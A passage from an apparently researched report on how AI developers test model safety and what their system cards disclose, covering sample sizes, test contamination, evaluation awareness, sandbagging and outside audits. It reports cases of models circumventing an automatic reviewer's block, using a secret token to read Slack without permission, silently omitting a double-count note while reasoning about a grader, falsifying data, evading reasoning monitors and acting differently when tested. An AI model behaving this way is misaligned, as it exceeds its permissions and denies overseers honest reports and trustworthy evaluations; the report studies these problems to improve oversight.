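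According to Kaur, developers routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never report how often their tests succeed against those models. Anthropic's browser test comes closer than most to providing this comparison. Its attacks broke 71 of 129 environments when Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards, and the same attacks broke none with safeguards on. The clean result is more convincing because the attacks were clearly capable of finding a weakness. OpenAI's short account of the four firms includes no such comparison. OpenAI could have asked the firms to also attack an early version of GPT-5.5's protections that the UK AI Security Institute had already broken.

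A control has to be about as hard to break as the model under test. A red team might defeat last year's safeguards every time and still miss a subtler weakness in this year's. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to measure, because testers would first have to establish that a model is acceptable. Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit when nobody can estimate that rate.

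### From test prompts to real use

The upper bound applies only to requests drawn from the same source as the test prompts. Suppose one kind of request makes up one in 10,000 of the prompts a test draws from but 5% of what users send, and the model fails on it every time. A test of 520 prompts would produce no failures about 95% of the time, even though the model would fail on 5% of real requests.

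A developer therefore needs an assumption that links the test to real use. If the developer could show that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the upper bound on the real failure rate would be at most ten times the bound from the test, or 5.7% for the 520 prompts. Developers often assume instead that their prompts are harder than everyday requests, so real failure rates are lower. This is plausible for sets built from difficult cases, but the test can't support it because it is a claim about what users ask.

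The 2.0% upper bound on Opus 4.5's failure rate may have been correct for coding requests like the 150 in the test, but it didn't apply to the long Petri conversation in which a cover story got the model to write attack code.

Kaur tried to measure how far two popular test sets are from ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and 400 prompts from HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. One method compared words and short phrases, and the other compared meanings, using a neural network that represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers. On both, higher scores mean greater similarity.

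| Comparison | Similarity by wording | Similarity by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Test prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled real queries. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since a list of harmful requests covers a few subjects while users ask about many more. The gap is less clear on another of Kaur's measures, the distance between whole collections. The two test sets were 0.014 to 0.022 apart and about as far from the real queries, at 0.014 to 0.020.

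The comparison also leaves out attackers, the people these tests are mainly about. Kaur's real queries come from ordinary users, and a set of harmful requests could be very different from those queries but still similar to what attackers send. Checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur thinks building one should come before making the existing test sets larger.

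### What a developer would need to publish

Kaur reviewed nine reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one harm rate in them, the Claude 2 figure, came with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine described how closely related the prompts or answers were. Some newer cards report counts more fully. Anthropic's card for Opus 5, for example, gives the number of scenarios broken and the number of attempts in its prompt-injection tests.

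In Kaur's reporting template, developers give the exact number of trials and failures for each category of harm and define what counts as a trial. They also report how many answers the testers sampled per prompt, how closely related the results were, and what upper bound follows. For these fields, developers mostly publish numbers they already have. Other fields require new work, such as measuring the success rate against a positive control, assessing the distance from real use, and testing reworded prompts and kinds of attack that the developer had held back.

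Kaur also wants developers to record the categories, the sample sizes and the decision rule before testing, so that they can't choose a more flattering standard afterwards. If a harm may be too rare for any practical test to detect, the template calls for the developer to state that a result with no failures can't establish safety in that category and to name the other evidence it is relying on.

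## When the model has trained on the test or recognises it

The calculations in the previous section assume that a model treats a test prompt like any other request. That assumption can fail if the test prompts leaked into the model's training data, if the developer trained the model against the kind of attack the test uses, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't fix any of these problems.

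### Leaked test prompts

Developers train language models on internet text, which can include published test sets and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A contaminated model can score well because it recalls the right answer or has learned to refuse one wording of a harmful request, and still fail when a user words the request differently. Claude Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026, so BBQ, XSTest and HarmBench are old enough to have been in its training data. The BBQ result is weak evidence against wholesale memorisation, since a model that had memorised the answers would not have missed 18.4% of the questions that gave enough information to answer.

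A developer can detect contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, after GPT-6 Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting. In one task, Astra had failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, so its lead was probably real even if contamination had inflated the perfect score.

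A model with a search tool could also look up the answers during the test. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes the blocklists for two search-based tests, which were presumably meant to prevent this.

Descriptions of tests may change a model's behaviour even if the prompts never leak. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that models that learned about evaluations in training may act more safely without mentioning that they are being tested. Even private prompts lose some of their value if a developer repeatedly uses scores on the same set to choose between training methods.

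### Training against the attacks in the test

Training a model on attacks is a legitimate way to make it safer. But if the training attacks and the test come from the same attacker, the model may have learned that attacker's habits, and its score would then overstate how well it resists other attackers.

The 18-fold fall in Astra's failure rate on indirect prompt injections, described earlier, was measured with GPT-Red, which OpenAI had also used to train Astra. On Gray Swan's attacks, which came from outside competitions, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell only from 27.0% to 8.5%. The difference in units explains little of the gap. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a 3.5-fold fall.

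Astra therefore improved about five times as much on the tests that resembled its training as on the outside tests. The two sets of attacks cover different tasks, so familiarity with GPT-Red may not explain the whole difference. The outside result is still the better guide to how Astra would handle a new attacker.

A developer can check for this problem with a held-out attacker, one that it didn't use in training, as OpenAI did in its jailbreak tests of Astra. But the attacker gradually stops being held out if the developer uses the test results to decide how to train the next model.

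Another check is to write the test after training has finished. OpenAI did this for two tests of whether a model respects restrictions at work. In one, an automatic reviewer had just blocked the model's action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In the other, the model met a barrier such as an access error, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Astra can't have trained on either test, so these results are fairly good evidence that its training carried over to new situations.

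The planted-target test described earlier, in which Astra made no attacks, is harder to classify. OpenAI developed the test after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and didn't build training environments to match it. But Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

OpenAI added these details on 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the card. In the same revision, it warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider it alongside the remaining failures, evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's short launch summary, called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning evaluation awareness, but the card's version of that paragraph now mentions it.

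### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In an early example from 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote in the middle of a task that someone might have inserted a sentence to check whether it was paying attention. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it expects its answer to be graded, or worse because it treats its actions as having no real consequences.

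*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers scored higher than its predecessors.

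The UK AI Security Institute found a similar trend when it tested Opus 5 for Anthropic. Opus 5 could tell a real transcript from a synthetic reproduction 95% of the time when shown both, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. Yet it rarely mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test. It did so in 9.8% of runs where it worked as a research agent, and in 2.8% of runs where it continued a transcript in which it had already begun to undermine safety research. The institute attributes these low rates to its new methods for making test environments realistic.

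Those methods evidently made the model mention tests less often, but it could still recognise one when asked. This doesn't show whether it had noticed during the task. The institute therefore cautioned that Opus 5's good results might not represent its behaviour in real use, although the model continued to undermine the research in only 2 of 1,482 runs.

Adding realistic details may also be the wrong way to make models less aware that they are being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that this awareness depended on how plausible the task was, rather than how realistic the scenario looked. Convincing company emails won't help much if nobody would give an AI the job they describe.

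### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI tracks a broader behaviour it calls verbalised metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. For example, a model might leave a planted target alone because it has worked out that the target is a trap. The test would record good behaviour but would not show what the model would do with a real target.

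To measure both, OpenAI has an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the tested model's reasoning. OpenAI gives this monitor background on each test so that it doesn't count a general remark about being graded as spotting the trap. The monitor still has to infer from the text whether the reasoning caused the behaviour. OpenAI compares tests where a model shows metagaming to contaminated tests.

Astra showed more metagaming and oversight gaming than GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests and less on others, and its metagaming increased slightly during training. Both models metagamed much more in the planted-target test than in ordinary coding work. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was also about the trap. GPT-5.6 Sol still attacked the planted targets more often than not, so reasoning about a trap evidently doesn't always prevent a model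 from attacking the target.

These measurements count only what a model writes down, which is why the September revision put more emphasis on the word "verbalised". Astra often writes less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so comparing the two may understate Astra's share.

### Looking inside the model

A model may recognise a test without saying so in its output. Developers can look for this recognition in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a signal of being tested in the activations of all six open models it examined.

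Anthropic used a tool that translates Opus 5's activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. A Claude model then searched transcripts for places where the descriptions didn't match the written reasoning, and people reviewed the patterns it found. One of the main patterns was that Opus 5 represented a task as having a grader or hidden test to satisfy.

In one case, Opus 5 was auditing expenses under instructions that didn't mention grading. It noticed that its method would count the same receipt twice, and wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient". The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. A monitor reading only the model's reasoning would have seen no sign that a grader was involved.

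This is good evidence that Opus 5 can take a grader into account without writing about it, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic mostly examined ones that its monitors had flagged as concerning. The tool's descriptions could also be wrong, since they are another model's attempt to put numbers into words.

### Sandbagging

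Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score can lead a developer to release a model with weaker protections.

Anthropic had a model review 850 Opus 5 transcripts for signs of sandbagging or other strange behaviour. Of these, 500 came from chemical and biological tests of the helpful-only version, 200 from cyber tests and 150 from AI research tasks. The reviewer rated 18 transcripts above the lowest level of concern on a ten-point scale. In 16, Opus 5 had found a way to get extra points from the grader and declined to use it because that would be cheating. In the other two, both from biology tests, it left possible improvements out of one answer and produced the other by a different method from the one it had described.

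The 16 refusals to cheat slightly lowered the scores but made them more accurate measures of skill. Anthropic concluded that it had generally seen no sandbagging that would have affected the results. The review was light and relied on what the model wrote, so it could have missed a model that gave worse answers without explaining why. This is a practical concern because OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it.

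### Replaying real tasks

Developers can avoid many of the signs of an artificial test by building it from real work. OpenAI built a deployment simulation for Astra from 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had Astra write a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A monitor then checked for 11 kinds of misaligned behaviour and rated severity from 0 to 4. OpenAI repeated the process with GPT-5.6 Sol.

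| Result on 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Runs with written evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

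If the two models were equally likely to misbehave and the flags were independent, chance would produce a split as uneven as 73 to 34 less than once in 1,000 trials. Written awareness of being tested doesn't explain the difference either, because Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3 when OpenAI excluded every task where either model had mentioned a test.

The result depends on the monitor catching misbehaviour about equally well in both models. Astra's advantage would disappear if the monitor caught its serious misbehaviour less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A gap that large seems unlikely, but Astra's reasoning is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so part of the improvement could come from missed cases.

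OpenAI also checked whether the replays looked real by showing GPT-5.6 Sol the original and replayed versions of a task and asking which was real. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. This result is less reassuring about Astra, which may be better at spotting the difference.

Astra might also notice that it hadn't written the earlier turns. Li and colleagues found that conversations keep traces of the model that wrote them. Even when another model rewrote the last nine messages, the original model still affected how test-like the conversation seemed. Replays also cover only the kind of work in the original records. OpenAI considers this simulation more useful for predicting risks inside the company than how customers' agents will behave.

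### Does recognition change behaviour?

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test usually makes little difference. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests in the two settings. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that written awareness had a limited effect on behaviour.

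*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests, with and without added framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The drop under the grader framing suggests that a test can make a model look safer than it is, but the similar drop under the real framing means the models may have been reacting to how serious the request seemed rather than to being graded. Only 21 of the 140 framing effects on individual models were statistically significant, and most of the models were small.

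Other experiments changed the recognition itself and found larger effects. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave when tempted. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation, though the intervention might also disturb other parts of the model's thinking.

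Removing the written signs that a model recognises a test doesn't necessarily stop it from behaving differently during tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to write code in a slightly different style during tests. A 7.0% difference in style remained after they had eliminated every detected mention of a test from its reasoning. Because they had trained the model to behave this way, the experiment shows that silent recognition is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

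Recognition can make bad results hard to interpret too. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences. This could apply to the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking tests, where Astra attacked outside software projects. According to OpenAI's card, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The higher rate that the institute published later probably comes from a different set of runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed this, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models attacked after wrongly deciding that parts of a real environment were simulated.

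Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was the most sceptical of Astra's good results. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the limited time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

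The test awareness that Astra expressed in writing can't easily account for an improvement that large. Suppose Astra never falsified data in the 50.6% of runs where it mentioned a test, and falsified data as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in the rest. It would then have falsified data in about 18% of all runs, roughly 100 times the observed rate. Either Astra is less inclined to falsify data in this task, or it recognised nearly every run as a test and often didn't mention it. OpenAI could help distinguish between these explanations by suppressing Astra's internal signals of being tested and running the task again.

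## What developers disclose, what they leave out and what the law requires

Readers can't account for a weak grader, a small sample or a model that recognised the test unless the developer reports it. Developers publish anywhere from very little to hundreds of pages about a new model, and even the longest cards leave out facts that would take one line to state.

### Two of the fullest cards

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra are good examples of how much a developer can disclose. The table compares them on the details used in earlier sections.

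| Detail | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of harm | Overall rate across 16 policy areas, with comments on the weakest | Separate rate for each category |
| Number of prompts | Given for several tests, such as 61 malicious coding requests | Given for some tests, such as 54,218 replayed tasks |
| Sample prompts or cases | A few, such as questions from BBQ | A few, such as incidents from the replayed tasks |
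| Grader | Named for the behavioural audit | Named for the check on reasoning about graders |
| Safeguards on or off | Stated for most tests | Stated for harmful requests, but not for GPT-Red's indirect injections |
| Multi-turn tests | Yes | Yes |
| Human red-teaming effort | About 100 hours by one firm on cyber safeguards | Four firms, with no number of people or hours |
| Outside testers named | Gray Swan, Trajectory Labs, UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, UK AI Security Institute, but not the four red-teaming firms |

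Each company is more open on some points than on others. OpenAI's separate rates show that gore was Astra's weak category. Anthropic gives an overall rate, so readers have to rely on its comments to learn where Opus 5 did worst. But Anthropic gives the number of scenarios and attempts in its prompt-injection tests, so readers can work out how the failures were spread. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations in its extremism test, so readers have to guess it from the pattern of the percentages.

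One company's cards can also differ from month to month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update published on 7 October, has a separate section on multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and came out 19 days later, has sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection but no separate one on multi-turn attacks. OpenAI may have put those results in the general jailbreak section, but the change still makes it harder to track this weakness from model to model.

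Small choices about the test set can change a score greatly. For its GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI adapted a public jailbreak test and removed the examples that all its models, including the old GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. This makes the test more informative but lowers the score. If the easy examples had made up 80% of the original set, a model that passed 90% of the remaining ones would have scored 98% on the whole set. A company that kept the easy examples would therefore look safer than OpenAI even if its model were no safer, and readers can notice this only because OpenAI disclosed the filtering.

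Companies often leave out details like this when they repeat a result elsewhere. In its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI repeated Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks beside GPT-5.6 Sol's much lower one, but the sentence leaves out the number of prompts and the card's warning about that comparison. The margin of error on Astra's score would be about 5.5 percentage points with 100 prompts and under two with 1,000.

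The detailed cards do include unflattering results. The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that the company adjusted how both new models refuse high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the summary at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, approved of the plain reporting of the jailbreak problem, which he described as only partly mitigated. OpenAI could easily have left the jailbreak problem out of the summary, so including it is some evidence that the company doesn't simply select favourable results.

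### Developers that publish less

In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four large American developers. Anthropic had a 244-page card for Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI had a card for GPT-5.5. Google split its material between a model card and a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. For Meta, VentureBeat listed the Llama models, which anyone can download, and a collection of safety tools called Purple Llama, but no card for a closed model.

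Outsiders can test a downloadable model without the developer's permission, which partly makes up for sparse documentation. But few could afford to repeat a large company's testing, and their own tests wouldn't reveal what the developer knew when it released the model.

The Future of Life Institute found wider gaps in an earlier comparison, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which covered what seven developers reported in July 2025 about tests of dangerous abilities. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It rated the detail on biology and chemistry tests as high for Claude Opus 4, whose card described at least ten evaluations over 16 pages, and moderate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found no reported tests for DeepSeek R1, a widely used Chinese model.

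DeepSeek may have run tests privately, and R1 is too old to show what the company reports now. The absence of published tests is still a finding, because it left buyers of R1 with nothing to check, whereas buyers of Claude Opus 4 could look for mistakes in Anthropic's method. A ranking that scored only published failures would wrongly favour the company that published none.

Developers document agents, the products that use a model to act through tools, even less. Of the 30 agents surveyed in the AI Agent Index, only four had their own system cards. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 and no data from outside testing for 23. Only five agents had any published security incidents or concerns. Of the five Chinese agents, one had a published safety framework or compliance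 standard.

Many of these developers rely on a card for the underlying model, which isn't enough because an agent's instructions and permissions also affect how it behaves. In OpenAI's workplace tests, for example, a confirmation policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes. A customer who knows only the model's rate can't tell how often the agent they are buying will make such mistakes.

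### STREAM and the reporting of biological and chemical tests

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues published a close comparison of three of the best-documented models of the previous spring: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They left out some other companies because those companies had published either no report on their leading models or too little about biological and chemical tests to assess.

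The group used STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests that group member Tegan McCaslin had helped to write. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat a test is relevant to, how testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's best performance, the scores, the human or other baseline, and how the developer interpreted the result. For most tests, two of the researchers separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partially or not at all. The whole group then settled disagreements and sent its assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment. The checklist did not cover red-teaming or uplift trials.

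Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were met at least partially by at least one report, and eight were met fully. The reports met fewer criteria for individual tests. The o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biological-risk questions. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

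These totals treat every criterion as equally important, so they are a rough guide to how much a reader could learn. But they show that developers could improve their reports by copying one another. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find faults in laboratory protocols, Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI did the reverse. Reporting both would have required no new method.

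Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One comparison favored the model because the virology experts had answered a harder version of the test.

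OpenAI's virology result shows why question format matters as well. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on questions with a single correct option, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio made its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But a reader who didn't know that the easier version might be saturated could have missed a real improvement in a dangerous skill.

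None of the three reports included sample questions from the tests that Reed and colleagues examined. Anthropic described one private set as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps needed to make them. From that number, a reader can work out that a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points. But without an example, outsiders could not tell whether the questions required textbook facts or the kind of planning a weapons programme would need.

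The reports also lacked a full account of elicitation, the methods testers use to get a model's best performance. Without that account, a low score might mean that the model lacked the skill, or that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. No developer specified a concrete result that would have disproved its conclusion about the model's abilities. OpenAI has since made some progress with its 80% warning threshold for one of Astra's laboratory tests, which is the sort of figure readers need.

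### Audits of wider disclosure

Biological tests may be the best-documented part of a model card. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics and nonprofits did more thorough work on bias and harmful content, but they couldn't replace the developer on other subjects, such as where the training data came from or who moderated content. The decline in bias reporting is striking because Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards mainly to address unequal error rates.

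Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of the most advanced models rarely reported results on public tests of responsible AI, such as those for fairness. It also found that transparency fell in 2025 after improving the year before.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) assesses how transparent companies are overall, including about their data and the effects of their products. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own transparency reports. The index team prepared the reports for the other six, which included Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. A company that writes its own report can point to details that outsiders might overlook, so a gap between two companies' scores may partly reflect their willingness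 to take part.

Most tests reported in model cards take place before release. Readers would need to know what happened afterwards to tell whether the tests predicted real problems. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looked at this for 13 organisations. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, who wrote the report, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

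Partnership on AI judged that the leading organisations had made significant progress on sharing how people use their models and moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations. It judged that the rest of the field had made only limited progress on such reporting. Companies report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but the public doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are. This makes it very hard to check a developer's claim that its test prompts are more difficult than everyday requests.

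### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have three serious reasons for keeping parts of a test private. A list of successful jailbreaks or a detailed question about weapons could help someone misuse a model. Published prompts can leak into training data, which spoils the test. Some details, such as how a company trained its model or built its safeguards, are commercially sensitive.

Reed and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the first two problems. A developer can publish just one example from a private set, which reveals little of the test, and remove any dangerous part of it, as OpenAI had done elsewhere. STREAM also gives credit for withheld details if the developer explains the omission and an outside party confirms the details.

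These reasons don't cover many of the omissions in current cards. Disclosing the number of prompts in an extremism test wouldn't help an extremist or contaminate training data, and neither would disclosing a confidence interval. Publishing the hours spent on a successful red-teaming campaign could help attackers estimate how long they might need. But when four firms find nothing that meets the developer's criteria, their hours mostly show how much effort they made. In Kaur's review of nine reports, only one harm rate came with exact counts of failures and trials, which suggests that leaving out such details is an old and widespread habit.

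Some omissions probably occur because companies have little incentive to disclose the information. In interviews for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, practitioners said that companies often give social impact disclosures low priority unless they help to sell a product or satisfy a regulator. If that is also true of safety tests, a requirement from customers or the law will improve reporting more than a template that makes it easier.

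### Evaluation Cards and public trackers

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared record for test results. The proposal draws on 730 recommendations from 52 papers on good practice, and on interviews with people who build, run or use tests. Its software collects existing results from public databases and matches the different names that sources use for the same model or test, so developers don't have another form to fill in.

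Each score gets a path that shows what it measures. For example, the path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" shows that the score is accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one version of that test, in results from Artificial Analysis. The record also has flags for whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with other scores.

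Reuel and colleagues applied the system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length, was missing. When both developers and outsiders had reported on the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

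For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second score to check it against. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the group's 5% threshold in about half of cases. The organisations may have used different settings, and readers who don't know the settings can't tell whether one of them made a mistake.

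The figures on missing settings may slightly exaggerate the problem because the run data come from a community repository, where a blank can mean that nobody copied the detail from the original report. The larger limitation is that the system can't recover anything a developer never published. It could show that a card omits the number of prompts, which would embarrass a company whose competitors provide it, but it couldn't produce an independent score for Anthropic's private set of harmful requests.

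In public trackers, an outside body compares companies so that readers depend less on what each developer chooses to publish. Gray Swan's tracker, from December 2026, benefits from the company's experience. Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on its attacks, and the company says in *Research-First AI Security* that its testing network has more than 23,000 red-teamers. But Gray Swan also sells testing and protection to the laboratories that build the leading models, so a bad score could upset a customer or persuade one to buy more. Readers need to know which of the companies it scores are paying it, although those payments don't in themselves make its results wrong.

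### Auditors with private access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that better public reports can't solve the whole problem, because some information should remain confidential and much of it needs an expert to interpret. Other industries handle this by letting independent auditors examine private records and publish a conclusion. Investors, for example, can read an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing every invoice.

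The group wants auditors to examine the whole company because a model can do harm before its release, its safeguards help little if someone can steal it, and a good test changes nothing if managers ignore the result. Auditors would need access to training records, the model's internals, records of safety decisions and staff. They would set their own measures, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

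Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. The second, which they consider a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more private information and a broader look at the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

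An auditor paid by the company may go easy on it to keep the work. Brundage and colleagues propose rules on disclosing financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body to audit the auditors. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, which would lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Developers change their safeguards often, so a conclusion reached before release could be out of date within weeks.

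OpenAI has begun a limited programme of outside assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models in training. OpenAI connected the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls.

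Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and they give the assessors some protection. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

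The limits are also substantial. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broad survey but will instead study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

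In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the programme falls well short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

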